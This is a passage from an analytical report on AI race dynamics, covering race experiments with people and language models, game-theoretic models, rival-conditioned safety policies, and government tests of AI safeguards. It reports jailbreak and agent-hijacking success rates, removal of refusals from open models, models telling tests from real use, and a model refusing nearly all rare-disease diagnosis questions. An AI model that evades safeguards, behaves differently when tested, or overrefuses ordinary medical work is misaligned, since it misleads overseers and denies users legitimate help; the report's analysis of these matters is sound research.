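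In the model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, described earlier, the offset can be larger than the gain when a weak rule binds only the specialist that adapts an AI. The offset comes from a supplier's response rather than a rival's. No customers, researchers or capability move, so a government that looked only for displacement would miss the harm.

### What people did in a race experiment

All of these results assume that developers work out their best reply. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually respond. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In the race described earlier, unsafe development moved a player half a step further each round than safe development and earned more points immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, compared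 with about 1 or 2 for a typical round.

Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who was always unsafe. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, so a player who was behind risked nothing by being unsafe unless it caught up.

Greater danger deterred people less than one might expect. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare only the two higher levels and added the 10% group later.

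The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In the researchers' fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen safely had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafely next if the opponent had just chosen unsafely. That would raise an even chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%. But in another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the estimated effect shrinks by more than half and is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore only reflect similar players being paired together.

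The effect of falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The study's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

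To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four kinds of player. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and two copy the opponent's last move after starting either safely or unsafely. In the model's main version, when the maximum risk is 60%, the most successful kind starts unsafely and then copies. Two such players stay unsafe for the whole race, so an observer couldn't tell them from two players who are always unsafe. But if one of them switched to safety and stuck to it, the other would follow a round later. A developer may therefore have to hold back for a while to find out which kind of rival it faces.

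This model is a rough guide at best. In a reconstruction by Pham and colleagues, its main version predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, which is very different from what people did. It fits the data better only when the modeled players choose much more randomly.

### What language models did in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against itself, and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. The table covers six of the models. Its last column shows which fact about the race best predicted a player's next choice.

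| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing strong |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it hardly responded to its opponent. So two developers with the same record of caution might react very differently when a rival slows down.

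The models also differed in how they reacted to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers told it to act as a risk-taking executive, it was unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). This reversal may not be a reaction to leading, because a player that is often unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

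Instructions affected the models' choices far more than the company's position in the race. Describing the executive as highly risk-loving, the most extreme setting, rather than as the most cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make development decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than whether the company is ahead.

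These results provide little evidence about how companies would respond to restraint. Each model played only against copies of itself, so none had to respond to a rival with a different policy. The models also may not have understood the game well. The main test of understanding covered only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

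### When a restriction turns a leader into a laggard

Suppose a law makes the leading developer choose safely every round but leaves its rival free. If the human results carry over, the rival has two reasons to be more careful, because it sees its opponent acting safely and no longer has to catch up. But a rival that got ahead by acting unsafely may continue to do so, since the human data show no sign that a lead makes such players safer. The rival's behavior before the restriction may therefore predict its later behavior better than whether the restriction puts it in front.

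The restricted developer has the opposite incentives because it is falling behind a less careful rival. The law prevents it from skipping the precautions that inspectors check, but it may save time on precautions the law doesn't mention, or rush as soon as the restriction expires. A government that judged the restriction only by the developer's conduct while it was in force would miss that later rush. Keeping some safety requirements in place until the developer has caught up would reduce this danger, but it would also prolong the rival's lead.

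The experiment can't show how large any of these effects would be. Players fell behind because of their own choices, whereas a law would set a developer back regardless of its choices, and no outside authority in the game could require players to develop safely. A direct test would randomly assign a handicap to some leaders, require others to play safely, and track both players after the requirement ended.

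## Fear of careless rivals and safety rules tied to them

A developer that expects less careful rivals to take over whatever it gives up has a reason to hurry now and to make weaker promises to stop later. If several developers expect this of each other, they can all become less careful, even if no restriction exists and none of them was less careful than the others to begin with.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

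Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers, either of which could release AGI first. The model first appeared in December 2025. Let V be what AGI is worth to the winner, I the cost of releasing it, s the safety level and D the loss that each developer suffers in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth

sV − (1 − s)D − I.

If the rival goes first with an equally safe system, the developer gains nothing from a success but suffers just as much from a disaster. Going second is therefore worth

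−(1 − s)D.

The loss from a disaster is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when the developer compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/s, however large that loss is. The table uses invented numbers, with a release cost of 10 and a safety level of 0.8.

| Loss to each developer in a disaster | AGI's value above which going first beats going second | Value above which going first beats no release at all | Value above which a release benefits the two developers together |
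|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", because developers there release a system they expect to leave them worse off. If the loss is 1,000 and AGI is worth 13, a developer expects to lose 199.6 by going first and 200 by going second, so it goes first. A worse disaster widens this range without delaying the release. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds its fire usually survives, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

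Almost all of this depends on the assumption that the rival will release its system if the developer doesn't. If waiting meant that nobody released AGI for another year, the developer would avoid the disaster for that year, and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster would exceed the gain from going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can watch each other and respond also hold back if the hazard is high enough. Tan's result therefore applies to developers that have already given up on stopping each other.

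### When each side thinks the other is less careful

Now suppose a developer believes that its rival's safety level, s_r, is lower than its own. Going first then has an extra benefit, because it prevents a more dangerous release. That benefit is worth

D(s − s_r),

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The size of the disaster now matters, but it makes the developer move earlier. With a loss of 1,000, a difference of one percentage point is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of release. The developer would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

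Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as people who justify competing partly by the danger of leaving AGI to someone else. Each may be right about some rival, but they can't all run the most careful company.

An extension of Tan's example shows how developers may release AGI sooner when both hold this belief. Suppose that AGI's value doubles every year, a year of safety research halves the chance of disaster, and a disaster costs each developer 100. If the developers consider each other equally careful, one of them releases AGI when it is worth 12.5 and the chance of disaster has fallen to 20%. If each instead thinks the other's system is 6.25 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster than its own, both are willing to go first a year earlier, when the chance is still 40%. Each then expects to lose about 46 whether it goes first or second, compared with 20 a year later.

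| What developers A and B believe | First release | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally careful | Starting date | 20% |
| Each thinks the other is less careful, and both are wrong | A year earlier | 40% |
| Both think B is less careful, and both are right | Eight months later, by A | 12.5% |

In the last row, B hurries less because it would rather A went first, so A can keep working on safety until B is about to move. The same difference in care lowers the risk if the developers agree on who is more careful, but doubles it if each thinks the other is the less careful one. An outside evaluator whose comparisons both sides trusted could slow this race without imposing a speed limit on either developer.

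A developer can also be right that its rival is less careful and still do harm by acting on that belief. If A really is more careful and releases a year early, the chance of disaster is 40%, compared with about 26% if it had let B release first a year later.

Tan suggests making developers put up a deposit, which they would forfeit if they released AGI without independent safety certification. By his formula, the deposit must be twice the loss from a disaster for a developer to take both sides' losses into account. Nobody could afford a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still delay the release. The winner could also share the prize. In the example with a loss of 100 and a safety level of 0.8, promising 40% to the second developer would be enough.

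Sharing the prize is less effective at stopping developers that race out of fear. If a developer thinks its rival's system is ten points more dangerous than its own, preventing the rival's release is worth 10 to it, the same amount it loses by releasing its own system. It would release first even if the two had agreed to split the prize equally.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reviewed these policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. Thirteen organisations had published a safety policy by October 2025, and at least six of them judged the danger of their own models partly by what competitors had released. The table describes four of those six policies as they stood then.

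| Company and date of policy | What can loosen its safeguards | Conditions or qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |
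| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Google DeepMind considers its recommended security levels effective only if the whole field adopts them |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Meta's critical threshold covers only a model without which the catastrophe would not occur |

Microsoft and Amazon measured how much a model adds to the tools people already have, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models among those tools. Meta's test seems the easiest to satisfy, because if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be essential to a catastrophe, so neither would cross the threshold.

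Anthropic's exception widened over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required the company to consult governments. The October 2024 version covered any developer whose missing safeguards posed a serious risk to the world. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Dropping a commitment to a unilateral pause makes sense if less careful rivals would take the company's place. But such a commitment can slow rivals if they believe it, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A company that drops it loses that influence and makes rivals less likely to trust its next promise. The loss may be small, because a commitment that a company can drop by itself was never very binding.

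### How each release becomes the next baseline

Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that the extra risk from its own models would be small if another developer had already released something just as dangerous. This argument is roughly the weakest-link rule, under which the least careful developer alone determines the risk. Williams and colleagues doubt the rule holds even for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't always use the model with the weakest safeguards and may do more harm with two models than with either alone.

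Accidents usually increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that two models with a 1% chance each of causing it could double the probability. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth arrives with a 3% chance. If their failures are independent, the total risk is 6.8%. If the first four then relax their safeguards until each has a 2.9% chance, the total is 13.8%. The first company to relax its safeguards adds about 1.8 percentage points, which it might well consider small.

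OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this, since 2.9% is less than 3%. Its promise not to meaningfully raise overall risk might prevent it, depending on what OpenAI counts as meaningful.

If companies only match the least careful one, standards can fall to that company's level but no further. Standards can keep falling if each company accepts slightly more risk than the riskiest available model poses. If ten successive releases were each 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original model. Each company would have made only a small change, because it compared its model with the previous release instead of the original standard.

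Mistakes about rivals make this worse. Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival, a company has to judge whether the rival's model is dangerous, whether it lacks equivalent safeguards, and whether relaxing its own would raise total risk. Danger is hard to judge even in a company's own models. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are harder to judge because companies keep some of them secret. If company A wrongly concludes that company B has no filter on dangerous biology questions and removes its own, B can then cite A's lack of a filter as a reason to remove the one it had all along.

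Williams and colleagues add that courts may not accept the excuse that others were just as careless. They use the analogy of a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his illness. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all the operators liable. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, though, and liability is a weak deterrent if the disaster would destroy the courts too.

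### The case for not stopping alone

A company that stops while its rivals continue loses revenue and probably staff, and may lose its influence over industry standards and laws. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Dario Amodei told the US Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only give power to adversaries with different values. It is also more honest for a company to adopt a flexible policy than a strict one it expects to abandon under pressure. OpenAI's version at least requires the company to tell the public when it relaxes a safeguard.

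How much care a company can give up to stay in the race depends on how dangerous its rival is. Suppose only the winner's care matters, the company's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's has a 20% chance. If the company keeps its safeguards, it wins 30% of the time and the total risk is 15.5%. If relaxing them would let it win half the time, its own risk could rise to 11% before the total risk increased. A rise to 8% would lower the total risk, but a rise to 15% would increase it, even though the company would still be safer than its rival.

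This defence is weaker if relaxing safeguards doesn't improve the company's chances much. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and give a company more say in future rules. Stopping alone may also achieve more than the defence assumes, since one lab's restraint still lowered the risk in Gan's three-lab model. A company using this defence should be able to say how careless a rival would have to be before it made sense to relax its own safeguards, because otherwise every company can use the same defence against every other.

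### What a country gains by dropping its rules

Governments reason similarly about rival countries. US Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. China removed a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, and some scholars think competition with the United States influenced its approach. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this reasoning works only if dropping rules produces a lasting lead, if the rules were slowing developers considerably, and if getting ahead adds more security than losing the safeguards takes away.

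His evidence against a lasting lead is that Chinese developers caught up quickly despite having much less money and computing power. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's. Ideas spread through published models, stolen information and researchers changing jobs, and they become cheaper to copy as training costs fall.

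A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI began to improve very fast. If followers catch up within months, deregulation gains little, but a country that slows down by itself also loses its lead within months, which is a problem for Abiri's own argument. His evidence therefore supports the claim that racing is futile better than the claim that unilateral restraint is safe.

Abiri also argues that good rules needn't slow developers much. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision and cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40%. The median time the US drug regulator took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. These cases show that governments can speed up an existing review, but not how much delay a review adds compared with having none. Abiri's own example of real delay is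 China's mandatory security assessment, which held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, about as long as many estimates of the whole American lead.

That delay still undermines a common argument for dropping rules in the United States, that Chinese developers face none. An American government that deregulated for this reason would be acting on a false premise, and China could then cite the change as a reason to weaken its own rules.

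Abiri's strongest point may be that the harm from dropping safeguards starts at once and falls partly on the country that drops them. He expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation soon, and easier access to biological weapons later. A country could win the race and still suffer all of these. But some safeguards protect the public much more than others, so the argument supports keeping tests of whether models help people make bioweapons more strongly than it supports keeping every rule that developers complain about.

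### Attempts to bind everyone

Rules that bind every developer would remove much of the reason to fear careless rivals. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that large numbers of out-of-control AI agents might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A summary accompanying The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) mentions a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers.

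Unlike a promise to stop alone, Amodei's call is for rivals to slow down too, but it doesn't commit them to anything. If each company will slow down only after the others have, none of them will go first, even if they all sincerely support a slower race.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It calls for audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, but even then each company would set its own pace.

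The Accord also leaves out many of the rivals its signers worry about. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, whose safety policies also compared their models with what was already available.

Adding a limit on speed would be harder than adding another audit. The signers plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that even this may raise concerns under competition law. An agreement among rivals to delay their products would probably raise more, so companies that want a common limit may need a government to impose or explicitly permit it.

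The audits could still reduce the fear of careless rivals. A company that wants to relax a safeguard because it believes a competitor lacks one could ask the competitor's auditor whether that is true. However, the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so the competitor could refuse to let its auditor answer.

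## What is known about displacement and differences in care

Without published audits, outsiders mostly have to judge how careful a developer is by testing the models it has released. The most detailed comparisons come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their tests don't directly estimate the safety differential, and there seems to be no published estimate of the displacement fraction for AI. The available figures measure related things and are easy to overinterpret.

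### What tests of safeguards have found

In September 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published test results for DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, the model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Both ratios are about 12. If the safety differential were 12, the break-even displacement would be only about 8%.

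GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did much better on a similar test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

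The two cyber results probably differ so much because the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and the ten tasks didn't. Real attackers have no reason to state their purpose, so the result from the ten tasks seems more relevant to them. The Decoder reports a similar finding from a joint AISI and CAISI test, in which Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, helped with both exploit development and offensive operations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open models as far behind on safety, whereas CAISI calls GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed".

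CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, and the American models with their companies' filters on. This comparison is fair for someone who downloads a model, but customers of Z.ai's own service may get different results. The test also understates what a skilled attacker can do, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse. GLM-5.2's good score on overt requests is therefore weak evidence of how well its safeguards would work against a determined expert.

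### Why a ratio of refusals isn't a ratio of hazards

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt on the American model has an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with near certainty on the DeepSeek model. The ratio between the two falls from 12 to about 1.2. If the American company bans the attacker after three attempts, the chance is 22% and the ratio is about 4.5. So how quickly a company notices and bans attackers can matter as much as how often its model refuses, and refusal tests don't measure that speed.

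Misuse is only one part of the hazard from a model. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of the hazard from a careful developer's model, and a rival's model is 12 times as hazardous for misuse but equally hazardous in other ways. The rival's model is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.1, times as hazardous overall. If misuse accounts for nine tenths of the hazard, the figure is 10.9. Nobody knows the right weight, and it would be different for models that could escape human control.

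An overcautious filter can increase displacement without reducing the hazard. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases, while Opus 4.8, an older model from the same company, refused none. Refusing to help with a diagnosis is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, so these refusals are poor evidence that Fable 5 is safer, and they give doctors a reason to use another company's model.

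Comparisons of companies' practices have a different weakness, because a published safety policy shows what a company intends to do rather than what it does. Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage the risks are still voluntary. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Incident counts would be better evidence if companies reported them consistently. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real computer systems during security tests. All four companies are American, but this is weak evidence that Chinese developers are more careful, because American companies may run more tests and disclose more of what goes wrong.

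For misuse, the evidence fairly clearly supports a differential above 1 between leading closed models and Chinese open-weight ones, mainly because no company can monitor or withdraw a downloaded model. These results seem compatible with any overall value from just above 1 to about 10. They hardly narrow the range for loss of control.

### How long Mythos had no equal

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. By 30 April, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences.

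The table combines AISI's results, as reported by AISI and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, with CAISI's results from July.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks (AISI) | 68.6% | 71.4% | No figure |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | 6 of 10 attempts, with a newer version | 3 of 10 attempts | No figure |
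| Difficult hacking puzzles (CAISI) | 65.6% | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's engine (CAISI) | 57.2% | 40.7% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on short tasks and puzzles, but not on building complete attacks. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user. That would give skilled attackers much of the ability before amateurs get it.

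None of this measures displacement directly. OpenAI was presumably developing GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic restricted Mythos, and would have released it anyway. Once it was out, people without access to Mythos could use it instead, so the restriction denied them only the difference in capability between the two models. Since GPT-5.5 is also a closed American model with filters and monitoring, the safety differential for anyone who switched to it was probably close to 1. The case suggests that the benefit of restricting one company's model can fade within weeks, which is a different problem from the restriction backfiring.

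### How far behind the substitutes are

Open-weight models take longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old one overall. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI reported that the American lead over China tends to be about eight months by its own measure.

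At AISI's pace, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But the lag probably varies by task. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks with American models released only a month or two earlier, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

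Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but this limits displacement only for a while. Users who switch to an open-weight model can't get equivalent capability during a two-month restriction on the newest closed model, but they probably can during a year-long one. A restriction may also lengthen the lag a little, because a model is harder for rivals to copy when fewer people can collect its answers as training data.

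*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) projects that a leading training run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while reproducing the previous generation's abilities will cost about $5 million. If this is roughly right, very few developers will be able to overtake a restricted leader, but a great many will be able to offer what it sold about a year earlier.

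China's limited computing power is another good reason to doubt that a Chinese developer could quickly take over the largest training projects if American companies gave them up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That figure compares two sites, not the two countries' total computing power. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia.

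China's limited computing power does little to stop customers from switching to Chinese models, because anyone can run an open-weight model on American hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips in the cloud. An American company could therefore replace Claude with GLM-5.2 without using any computing power in China.

The displacement fraction for American controls on chip exports would be the computing power Huawei supplied because of the controls, divided by what the controls kept out of China. The 7% doesn't measure that either. Some replacement has happened. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to DeepSeek. But the developer that buys a Huawei chip is usually the same one that would have bought an Nvidia chip, so the safety differential is about 1. Even complete replacement would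 only cancel the effect of the controls. The controls could backfire if they helped Huawei grow until it supplied more computing power than they had kept out, but Epoch's figure suggests that was still a long way off in late 2026.

### What Fable 5's users did

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the best case for estimating displacement, because it cut off a model suddenly and for reasons unrelated to what its users wanted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer the Mythos and Fable models. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) repeated the common prediction that Chinese developers could gain. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026), so users could switch to a weaker model without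 leaving Anthropic.

Many Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 during the shutdown. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown, using their public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Some of these carry a label naming the Claude model that helped write them. Before the shutdown, 82.3% of the programmers' Claude-labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During it, 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5, though Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it for part of that time.

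The 74.6% can't show how many people stayed with Anthropic, because work done with another company's model would carry no Claude label. In Hua's figures for all of the programmers' pull requests, the share with any Claude label was 16.5% in the three days when Fable 5 was available and 6.7% during the shutdown. The programmers opened about as many pull requests as before, so they did the unlabeled work with Claude, with another company's model, or by hand.

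These numbers put rough bounds on how much work left Anthropic for its rivals. While Fable 5 was available, it appeared on about 13.6% of all the programmers' pull requests (82.3% of the 16.5% with a Claude label). The share with a Claude label then fell by 9.8 points, to 6.7%. Rivals took between none and 72% of Fable 5's work, depending on how much of that drop was work that moved to them. The low end seems more likely, because the share had also been 6.7% before Fable 5 came out. The programmers probably used Claude more, and labelled it more often, in the excitement of the launch.

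Hua also found that losing Fable 5 had little effect on programmers' work. Access raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test of quality, since programmers accepted most of their own changes, but it suggests that Opus 4.8 was good enough for most everyday tasks. People who don't miss a restricted model have little reason to look for a replacement. Those who needed Fable 5 for something unusually hard had more reason to look, but nothing they could download was as capable.

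Traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, also suggests that the order itself led fewer people to switch than headlines implied. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, Z.ai's models handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, then 42, 36 and 50 billion on the three days after it. Traffic rose to 262 billion on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day. If the shutdown alone had driven people to Z.ai, traffic should have risen in the first three days, although two of them fell on a weekend.

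Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic fell by about 5% between the week of the order and two weeks later. If it had kept its share of the growing market, its traffic would have been about 18% higher. Neither figure is a displacement fraction, because the study doesn't quantify Fable 5's share of Anthropic's traffic. Some of the loss would have happened anyway, since Chinese models grew from about 2% of OpenRouter usage in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

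### The shutdown against the break-even threshold

An estimate based on the GitHub figures has to allow for the substitutes being weaker. On a CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80.1%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GLM-5.2 41.7%. If Mythos Preview is used as a stand-in for Fable 5, tasks that moved to Opus 4.8 were done with about 76% of the original capability, and tasks that moved to GLM-5.2 with about 52%. Test scores aren't a true measure of capability, so these are only rough weights.

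Let x be the share of Fable 5's work that went to GLM-5.2, and suppose the rest went to Opus 4.8, with the same hazard per unit of capability as Fable 5. If k is the safety differential between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's models, the change in hazard, as a fraction of the hazard from Fable 5, is

0.76(1 − x) + 0.52xk − 1.

| Share of work that went to GLM-5.2 | Change if k = 2 | Change if k = 4 | Change if k = 10 |
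|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −24% | −24% | −24% |
| 10% | −21% | −11% | +20% |
| 30% | −16% | +16% | +109% |
| 72% | −4% | +71% | +296% |

With a differential of 2, the shutdown lowered the hazard in every row, and would have done so unless more than about 86% of the work had left. With a differential of 4, it raised the hazard if more than 18% of the work left, and with a differential of 10, if more than 5% left. These thresholds differ from those of the simple break-even formula because most of the work stayed with Anthropic and GLM-5.2 replaced only part of Fable 5's capability.

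The label figures make it plausible, but can't confirm, that less than about 15% of the work went to GLM-5.2. If so, the shutdown probably reduced the hazard slightly unless k was above about 4.5. If the rest of the work moved to Opus 4.8, the reduction could have exceeded 24% only if k was below about 1.5, meaning GLM-5.2 was nearly as safe as Anthropic's models. This is a small benefit from switching off the company's best model, and it could easily disappear if Fable 5, with its heavier safeguards, was safer per unit of capability than Opus 4.8. The table also leaves out protective uses. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security firms at a time when companies were starting to use such models to find and fix flaws.

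The programmers in Hua's data are ordinary users with public projects, and all of them adopted Fable 5 quickly. Their behaviour is reasonable evidence about accidents that increase with use, but very poor evidence about what an attacker would do.

### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides the most direct evidence about attackers. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking software that security professionals had built for authorised test attacks and combining it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to commercial models).

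Attackers who use an open model are no longer subject to the closed developers' safeguards. Those who buy resold access still use a closed model, and its developer may notice the misuse and cut them off. The displacement fraction therefore covers only the first group. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers were in each group, or how many had moved to open models because a closed one had blocked them. Low prices would have drawn some attackers to open models even without restrictions on closed ones.

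The timing doesn't suggest that the June order caused the increase in attacks either. On 22 September, nearly three months after the government lifted the order, Martin reported that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws. The later increase fits the gradual spread of good open models and attack software better than a sudden move away from Fable 5.

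The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Restricting the most advanced closed models would therefore have done little to stop these attacks, even with no displacement. The NCSC said ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Restrictions could do much more against an attack that requires the most capable models, because the attacker would have to wait for open models to catch up or find someone willing to sell access.

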